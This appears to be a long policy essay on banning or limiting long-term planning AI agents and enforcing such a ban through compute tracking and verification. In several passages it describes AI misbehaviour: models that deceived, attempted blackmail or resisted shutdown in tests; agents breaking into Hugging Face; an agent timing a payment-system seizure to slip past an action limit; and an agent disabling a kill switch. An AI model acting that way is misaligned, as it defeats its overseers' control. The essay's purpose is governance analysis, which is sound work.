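In the abstract of his March 2026 talk, Cohen writes that pessimism, imitation and myopia "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability". He concludes that countries will have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

According to MONA, an agent trained on an expert's accurate estimates of which steps lead to more reward will, in theory, do at least as well as the expert. The loss comes from strategies the agent won't learn because its overseer can't recognise their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score.

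The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, says expert commentators seemed to grasp the move fairly well once they had seen it. Lindner expects MONA to produce agents well above human level, because people can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. He often finds a student's research proposal excellent even though he couldn't have come up with it.

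### What agents already do

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

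The effect on the economy is harder to see. The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". Companies still supervise their agents closely. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still needs to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

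### Whether a ban would forgo much

In his interview with Cohen for the Center for AI Policy, Kraus suggested that many people would support a ban on agents that threaten their families but would worry about losing models that help them. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% makes this worry more serious. If agents improve as much again, they could do most freelance work of this kind. A ban with a short horizon and a low capability threshold might stop companies from building these successors to products people already use. Kraus also said that businesses will by default build AI without constraints like the sealed room, presumably because they expect unconstrained agents to be more useful.

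The reply is that most of these uses need neither a long horizon nor superhuman planning. A freelance project ends when the client accepts the work, so an agent can do it well without giving any weight to what happens next year. If a law set the horizon limit at a month or more, developers could keep training agents for such projects. For longer projects, a person could do the long-term planning and give agents one task at a time.

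How much work this would add for managers depends on how many agents a company runs. In the earlier example, sixty agents worked one after another for a month to increase the shop's profit. If a manager spent half an hour reading each agent's report and assigning the next piece of work, that would take 30 hours over the month. Many companies would accept that. But a company that ran 10,000 such agents a day would need 625 managers working eight-hour days. The ban would be most burdensome where the agent is meant to replace the manager, as with an automated researcher that directs its own programme for a year.

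Developers could measure much of what the ban would give up. They could train two copies of a model, one with ordinary RL and one with MONA, and give both the same freelance projects. If the two did about equally well on projects of every length, a ban that permitted MONA would give up little. If the MONA copy fell further behind as projects got longer, the critics would have good evidence for their case. Filan has proposed the simpler experiment of training a Go program using approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far the first surpasses the second. Companies could also publish how often customers give agents goals that are months away and let them plan alone.

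Even a precise estimate of the benefits might not settle the dispute. Suppose the agents would provide benefits worth 2% of world output a year, and a ban would delay those benefits by five years. The ban would then cost 10% of one year's output. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of fifty years' output, the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the benefits were ten times as large, it would have to reduce the chance by more than 2 points. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 would reject the ban in both cases, while someone who puts it at 10% and thinks the ban would remove most of it would accept the ban in both.

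## Other ways of drawing the line since 2024

Planning horizon is one of several ways to identify agents that people might lose control of. Since 2024, researchers and legislators have proposed limiting how many actions an agent takes before a person steps in, capping an agent's measured degree of agency, forbidding agents that write and run arbitrary code, and banning systems whose abilities match or exceed people's. None of these proposals depends on the argument that an agent would seize its own reward. Osogami's comes closest, because it starts from Cohen and colleagues' warning about long-term planning agents, but it relies on the more general claim that taking control is often the best way to achieve a goal. The others address accidents, security breaches, concentrated power or loss of control in general.

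### Counting actions

Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person involved. In the simplest version of the proposal, the limit rises by one action at a time. Once officials know that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, they allow sequences of *T* actions, assuming that one more action adds only a little risk. If experience then shows that sequences of *T* actions are also very low risk, officials can raise the limit to *T* + 1.

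Earlier methods for keeping RL agents safe tried to steer them away from dangerous states. That can work in a small simulated grid, but nobody can list every state of the real world that might lead to a catastrophe, and no agent can observe them all. Developers do, however, decide which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record each one. They can leave out anything inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so that each remaining action is harmless by itself in ordinary circumstances. A few of these actions will probably be harmless together, but Osogami argues that nobody can be sure of this for thousands or millions of actions chosen to work together.

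A developer would file three things with a regulator, which would then decide whether to allow deployment. For a shop agent with a limit of 50 actions, the filing might contain:

- **Action space:** The agent can read the shop's records, change one price, order one product, buy one advertisement or send one message.
- **Autonomy limit:** A manager must step in after 50 actions, not counting the reading of records.
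- **Safety evidence:** The developer supplies records and test results for sequences of up to 49 actions.

One morning the agent changes 30 prices, orders 12 products and answers 8 customers, a total of 50 actions. Before it answers a ninth customer, it has to consult the manager, who can let it continue under careful supervision.

If the developer adds a tool for running scripts, the agent can use one action to run a program that changes 1,000 prices and orders 200 products. Fifty such actions would make 60,000 changes to the shop without exceeding the agent's limit.

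Officials could count every change a script makes, but then an ordinary sale on 1,000 products would take twenty times the allowed number of actions. They could also ban scripts. Osogami says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. An agent that can run any program would fail this test no matter how few actions it took, and so would most coding agents.

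Osogami lets developers define the actions and how to count them, and expects them to choose definitions that allow useful work. Developers therefore have a reason to pack as much as possible into each action. A regulator would need its own standard unit, probably a different one for each type of agent.

Splitting the work causes a similar problem. If the shop uses five agents with a limit of 50 each, together they can take 250 actions. Osogami would record their work as an *action graph*, which shows how each agent's actions depend on the others', and apply one limit to the whole graph, so the five agents would share 50 actions. A central program could keep the count. Without one, the agents would have to tell each other what they had done. Osogami has no solution for agents that work together without knowing it, such as a pricing agent that reacts to price changes made by a supplier's agent.

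How well the limit works also depends on what the manager does when the agent stops. An agent that keeps notes could carry out a 500-action plan in ten approved stretches, each of which looks harmless. If the manager approves each stretch after a ten-second glance, the limit achieves very little.

Before each increase in the limit, officials would need to see about 3 million sequences without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance of one is less than one in a million per sequence. If a company's agents completed 100,000 sequences a day, this would take 30 days, and going from 50 actions to 1,000 one at a time would take 78 years. Raising the limit by a tenth each time would take less than three years, but each increase would go further beyond the lengths already tested. Osogami intends the scheme to slow the growth of agents' autonomy, but probably few governments would accept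 a 78-year schedule.

More evidence wouldn't help against an agent that is waiting for its chance. If seizing the payment software takes 60 actions, such an agent has no reason to try while its limit is 59. Its record will be clean at every limit up to 59, and officials will then raise the limit to 60. Osogami's reasoning suits accidents that become gradually more likely as sequences get longer, but not a deliberate plan with a minimum length. A limit that stayed at 50 would still block the plan if it were enforced. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down, but a separate program that all its actions had to pass through would be safer.

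### Measuring and capping agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's agency inside the language model that runs it. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking people.
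- *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

A shop agent that scored high on all three would favour the cheapest option whatever the task, guess a supplier's terms instead of asking the manager, and try a fifth supplier after four had refused.

To measure these dimensions, Boddy and Joseph would use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues had already used probes to find and change a chatbot's picture of its user's age, gender, education and social position. Boddy and Joseph would train one probe to read a dimension such as persistence, and another to find the direction in which the model's activity changes as persistence increases. While the model ran, software would adjust its activity *h* at selected layers:

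*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction and *α* is how far to push. Each dimension would have a slider running from −1 to 1. If an official set persistence to −0.5 and the first probe read 0.3, the software would push against persistence until the reading fell to −0.5.

With a way to measure agency, regulators could require tests before deployment and set lower limits for riskier uses. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency. Governments could set a ceiling on agency, beyond which further development or deployment would be illegal. Boddy and Joseph justify this by pointing to tests in which language models deceived people, attempted blackmail or resisted being shut down, and their argument doesn't depend on those models pursuing reward.

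Nobody has yet shown that the sliders work, and Boddy and Joseph say their approach needs empirical validation. The experiment they build on changed what a chatbot assumed about its user, which may be much easier than changing how hard an agent pursues its goals. An outside program could also make up for an agent's lack of persistence by restarting it whenever it gave up. Officials could take these measurements only after a model had been built.

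Goal persistence is the dimension most like a planning horizon, but an agent can have one without the other. A program that tries passwords for hours is persistent but doesn't plan far ahead. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents running critical infrastructure might need high persistence to be reliable, along with low rigidity and low independence.

A regulator who set a single limit on agency would have to decide how much independence offsets a lack of persistence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by giving each system a profile with separate ratings for autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Regulators could then match their oversight to the profile, though they would have to set several limits instead of one.

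### Agents that write and run their own code

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws the line at a particular kind of freedom. Mitchell, Ghosh and their colleagues worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into seventeen months later. They divide agents into five levels, illustrated here with the shop.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
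| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing that the program does next | It summarises a complaint. |
| Router | Which path the program takes | It sends the complaint to refunds or repairs. |
| Tool call | How the program uses a tool | It chooses a new price and calls the function that sets it. |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop, using tools that people supplied | It works through the morning's prices, orders and messages. |
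| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes and runs its own program for bargaining with suppliers. |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025) sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and argues that nobody should develop those at the top level, which can create and run new code. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that runs code it has written itself can cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw.

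Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy, safety and security. They found that risks grow as people give up more control, and saw no clear benefit from full autonomy. They compared the danger to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found no missiles.

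The harms they describe include leaked conversations, drained bank accounts and agents hijacked by criminals. They mention that harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole, but their argument doesn't assume that an agent wants to control its reward. It therefore applies equally to agents that have only learned habits, which is an advantage over Cohen's argument.

The rule's main weakness is that coding agents now routinely write and run programs. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a secure test environment might remain legal. But such environments can fail, as OpenAI's did, so officials would have to judge whether the constraints would hold. The rule also misses systems that plan well but have fixed tools, such as a trading system that plans five years ahead but only places buy and sell orders.

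### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) targets systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can take many steps or complex actions without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, as GPT-4 could. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does this without being general.

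Regulation would become stricter as a system gained more of these qualities. Developers would often need a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on its use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
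| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, human control and a permanent off-switch |
| Over 10^27 operations in total, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre thinks legislation of this kind could take years, so he would change liability law first. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three qualities would have to pay for the harm it caused, even without being at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and in the worst cases go to prison. A developer could escape the stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build the most dangerous systems. But a company can't pay more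 than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and wants regulation to take over.

His way of counting computation addresses several of Osogami's objections to limits on training compute. The total includes all computation that could have affected an answer, whether it was used for training, for producing data with other models, or for answering. If a small model learns from a large model's answers, the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total. The count goes back only to the last time a person significantly changed the input, so capping it also limits how much computing can happen without human involvement.

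The limit on computing speed is loose, however. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had 100 billion parameters and wrote 100 tokens a second, together they would have used about 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, roughly 1/4,000 of the limit. The rules for systems strong in all three qualities would matter much more for such agents than this limit.

Aguirre fears that general, autonomous and highly intelligent systems would concentrate power in a few companies, replace most workers, spread new weapons, provoke war between great powers and escape human control. Reward seizure plays little part in his argument. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if developers could make such systems do what people want. A proof that a particular LTPA would never try to escape might satisfy Cohen, but Aguirre would still be concerned about who owned the agent.

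Aguirre's test is hardest to apply to the systems that concern him most. Judging by his examples, leading models in 2026 probably have all three qualities, so his approval rule would now apply to products already on sale. He expects the compute caps to apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips as hardware gets faster. He warns that developing any one of the qualities tends to strengthen the others, and suggests training "myopic" systems with limited planning ability as one way to prevent this.

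### Bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. They unveiled the bill on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

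*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

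The bill would ban both kinds permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, justifies the bill by citing the OpenAI incident, similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also points out that all three companies had promised to stop or delay work on systems they couldn't make safe.

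The first definition may be too broad. Current models already match people at a wide range of mental tasks, so a court could decide that the bill bans products used by millions. "Match or exceed" is a much lower standard than most people would expect from the word *superintelligence*. The second definition is closer to the danger Cohen describes, but officials couldn't safely test whether a system met it.

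In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. According to *UK ASI Draft Bill*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, the group drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would resist shutdown, improve itself and make copies of itself.

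ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, defines superintelligence by its power over the state. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody could establish this before building the system, so the draft also restricts three kinds of *precursor*:

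- **Resources** needed to build superintelligence, starting with computing power. Major suppliers would have to record who used it and, as far as they knew, for what.
- **Skills** that suggest a system is getting close. These are breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** that would make superintelligence much easier to build, starting with automated AI research.

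Under the draft, trying to build a superintelligence or intentionally working on automated AI research could lead to life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The courts would order the models involved to be destroyed.

The precursors make the draft easier to enforce in advance than the American definition, but they also widen it considerably. Work designed to materially improve one of the listed skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the intentions were good. A company that trained a model to test its customers' security could struggle to comply, because the same skill lets a model break in without permission. Automated research would remain legal if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. Like Osogami's limit, this exception depends on how carefully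 the person checks.

Neither bill is likely to pass. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual MPs rarely become law, and that the American bill conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is considering narrower national security measures instead.

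Some members of Congress have also proposed milder bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents. A kill switch would help with agents like those of 2026, but a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent (LTPA) would have reason to disable it.

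### Planning horizon in the bills

Neither the British draft's definition of superintelligence nor the American one mentions a planning horizon. The American definition refers to planning, but a plan to disempower humanity would count however long it took. Omitting the horizon has an advantage, because a system that could take over in an afternoon would be dangerous even if it never planned further ahead. But officials can ask about a system's horizon before training begins, whereas they can only forecast whether it will be able to overthrow a government.

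Which systems remain legal depends heavily on the test. The verdicts below assume that the LTPA proposal's minimum horizon is one month and that the systems were trained with enough compute to exceed the proposal's capability threshold.

| System | LTPA ban | Osogami, with a limit of 50 | Mitchell and colleagues | Aguirre | American bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading system that plans five years ahead but can only place orders | Banned | Legal, with a person stepping in after 50 orders | Legal | Legal, with a safety case if its use is risky enough | Legal, because its abilities are narrow |
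| Expert-level coding agent, trained on tasks lasting hours, that can run any program it writes | Legal, unless it pursues much longer goals in use | Probably illegal, because its possible actions are too open-ended | Illegal | Needs government approval before training | Probably banned |
| Text predictor that answers questions as well as experts in most fields | Legal | Legal, if each answer counts as one action | Legal | Needs registration and a safety case | Banned, if read literally |

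The American bill could therefore ban a pure text predictor, which Cohen considers one of the safer designs, without restricting the five-year trading system. A company could also avoid any one of the tests by keeping its agent's planning horizon short, its tools fixed or its abilities narrow, depending on which law it had to obey. A legislature might combine two tests, for example by requiring approval for any system that either plans far ahead or runs its own code. That would leave fewer gaps but cover more harmless products.

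### Licences and waiting periods

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, called for governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. They would also have to report security incidents and buy liability insurance.

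Bengio's reasons were misuse by groups such as terrorists, the concentration of power, and loss of control. His proposal therefore covers more systems than the *Science* article he co-signed in 2024, including models that don't plan at all. But it is less absolute, because a developer could get a licence for any system it could prove safe. A company might be able to prove this for a myopic agent or a text predictor. If Cohen is right about testing, licensing would for now amount to a ban on highly capable LTPAs.

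Requiring insurance is less convincing as protection against catastrophe. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have no such records for an AI takeover and couldn't pay the claims if one happened. Compulsory insurance would do more to reduce smaller harms, such as break-ins by agents.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause and proposed a less restrictive plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading AI companies would have to assess their systems' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

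Bengio would forbid training until a developer had proved it safe, whereas Amodei's plan appears to let training go ahead unless the government steps in. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. A 90-day waiting period would help if evaluators could find the problem in that time, but it would do little about an agent that behaved well for the whole period.

In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, the critic of a 10^25 limit, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can more easily afford assessments and resident evaluators than a small one. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly delay companies that already had the strongest models. A ban on highly capable LTPAs would also affect the largest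 developers first, because few others have enough computing power to build one.

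## How a ban would be enforced

Few companies could build a highly capable long-term planning agent today, so a government would know which ones to watch. It would have more trouble finding out what they were training. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting, as well as production controls that set who may hold and use the computing power, models and other resources that go into such an agent.

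During the roughly 15 months that President Biden's executive order was in force, American companies above its threshold of 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, their test results, and how they would reduce the dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that companies never had to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. To help enforce a ban on LTPAs, reports would also have to describe the training itself, including what the agent is rewarded for, how far ahead consequences count toward that reward, and how long a period any simulator covers.

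### One training run, from chips to finished model

Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations, more than the legal limit, to train an agent to run shops for years at a time. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, the company needs 30,000 chips for a little over three months. They would draw about 30 megawatts.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory these processors use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority could therefore require factories to report every AI chip they make, and buyers to report where they install the chips.

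The authority could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A violator could buy chips through a front company abroad or use chips sold before the registry began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for more than thirty clusters of 30,000 chips.

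If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider already records how many the company uses, for how long and how they are connected. The provider could verify the customer's identity and pass these records to the regulator. But the company could split the work among several providers, who would have to pool their records to notice. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each.

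Before training starts, the company would file its plan, and the regulator would compare the plan with the code. The company might describe the project as a coding agent for four-hour tasks and leave out a simulator that runs a year of trade in ten minutes.

Power and network use can reveal that somebody is training a large model. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection. The software also can't identify what the model is learning to do.

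To let inspectors check how it trained a model, a company could save a copy of the model at regular intervals and log the code and data it used in between. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of these intervals and check that they got the same results. If the company had falsified 5% of 1,000 intervals, rerunning 60 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a training run of 10^26 operations, this would take 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the original computation. Researchers have not yet developed a version of this method that is both provably secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

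When training ends, the company would report the model's abilities and where it keeps copies. Evaluators could look for abilities that the declared training doesn't explain. However, a company could secretly train an illegal model and use its answers to train a smaller model that appears to comply.

### Finding computers and reading objectives

An authority could use evidence about buildings, power and sales to locate every chip in this example and still not know whether the company was building a long-term planning agent (LTPA). To find out, it would need evidence about code, data and rewards, most of which is on the company's private machines.

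Size makes the first task easier. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites with the H100 speed assumed above.

| Chips of H100 class | Power | What is visible from outside | Operations in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building this small | 1.3 × 10^26 |
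| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that authorities could find most sites with at least 10,000 of these chips if nobody hid them. In the study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. They caution that this is only one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But if the legal limit were 10^25 operations, a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in about ten months.

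Inspectors would have to read the training code to identify long-term planners. They could check the discount factor, when rewards arrive and how much time a simulator covers. A developer could hide a long horizon by using another model's long-term forecasts as rewards. For example, an agent that runs a shop might be rewarded each night with a forecast of five years' profit, which the developer labels in the training code only as a "quality score" from a separate model. Inspectors would need to examine that model's training too.

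*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and several would suit a ban on long-term planning agents. An AI system could review all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Auditors could work full time inside the companies, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

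Whistleblowers could be especially useful because an engineer may know what the "quality score" is for. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A company or country might turn inspectors away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty or law could treat refusal as a violation in itself. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was in a building they couldn't enter before anyone could act.

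### The state of verification in 2026

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on AI models, data and code. Three use technology: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but warned that violators could probably get around the technology until engineers had developed and tested it much further.

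Their work covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it assumes that legislators have already written a measurable rule. A cap of 10^26 operations is measurable, but a ban on planning over a long horizon isn't until legislators specify which rewards, simulators and forecasts count.

The readiness ratings below are Ansari's. The cost of network taps comes from Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

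| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud records and site inspections | Who is using large clusters | Usable now |
| Timing checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Taps on a data centre's outside connections | What data entered and left | Less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost upfront |
| Rerunning parts of the training | Whether the declared code and data produced the model | Needs research |
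| Meters and locks built into chips | How much computation a chip has done, with the option of stopping it | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to become widespread |

Taps can protect secrets if they store only a fingerprint of the data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the original. An inspector could keep the fingerprints while the company kept the data. In a later audit, the company would have to produce data that matched the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this for everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

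Someone must then rerun the work, but the two sides might not trust each other's computers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side rerun it on machines it trusts and that they compare the results. An article in Lawfare explains that cryptography can also let a company run an agreed check on its private data and prove that the result is genuine without revealing the data.

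Another approach would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from running a model. The limits might work less well against reinforcement learning (RL), which uses much of its computing to have a model attempt tasks. A data centre allowed only to run models could generate those attempts and send the results to a small hidden site for training.

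Inspectors who relied on power meters alone could miss a large amount of computation. At full use, the 30,000 chips in the example could perform 3.8 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors could measure this only to within 5%, the company could hide 1.9 × 10^25 operations, more than Europe's 10^25 threshold.

Chips with built-in meters would be more precise, but their owners could tamper with them. Ansari thinks a government with an advanced laboratory could alter individual chips, though probably not thousands. He therefore suggests designing chips so that tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

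*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run confidential checks. Ansari estimates that putting meters inside chips would take longer, between five and a half and eight years. He worries that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, so many countries may be able to make advanced chips that no one could insist on the meters.

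Few people are working on the problem. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes a small group of engineers who are. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveys the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and sending inspectors. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

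A government could enforce a ban more easily at home, where it can search offices, question staff under oath and prosecute executives. Ansari thinks existing tools are adequate for domestic reporting and licensing. The government could probably enforce an LTPA ban against its largest companies now, though it would depend heavily on employees and auditors to reveal what the training was for.

### Cheaper training and borrowed models

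The computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so violators will be able to use smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to fail before other forms of enforcement do. Tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres would still work at lower computing limits, but would cost more.

A violator could also spread training across many sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one case, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest training runs. The violator would also still need to obtain chips, so a good registry would make evading the ban this way much harder.

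Governments might try to slow the fall in computing requirements by restricting research. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Inspectors are unlikely to find every cluster that small. They would have a better chance of detecting attempts to apply the improvements, since researchers often need much larger runs to learn whether an idea works at scale.

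Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would also make a ban harder to enforce. Under an LTPA ban, a company could still train and publish a powerful text predictor, which someone else could then retrain as a planner. Ansari reports that retraining typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24, which 100 chips in a container could perform within ten months.

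Turning a text predictor into an agent that can outwit people over years would probably take much more reinforcement learning than ordinary retraining does. Legislators could also count the computing used to train the original model towards the planner's total, which would make the retraining illegal. But that deters only people who expect to be caught, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. To prevent secret retraining, governments would have to control who may publish or hold the most capable models, including those that don't plan. The production controls could cover this, but they would greatly hinder researchers who study open models.

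### Secret government projects

A government, unlike a company, can build a data centre inside a military base and threaten employees who talk. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not confidently rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owners worked hard to hide it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Whistleblowers might reveal secret projects that satellites do not detect. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 300 people involved, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 95%, but with 30 it is 26%. A state would also choose loyal staff, who would be less likely to report it. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would make people who fear reprisals more likely to come forward.

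Employees would be less likely to expose a banned project as AI systems took over research, because fewer people would be involved. A project that now needs hundreds of specialists might need only a few dozen, and Scher warns that eventually it might need only computers. Governments therefore have reason to locate existing chips early, while large projects still employ many people who could report them.

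### Rival countries

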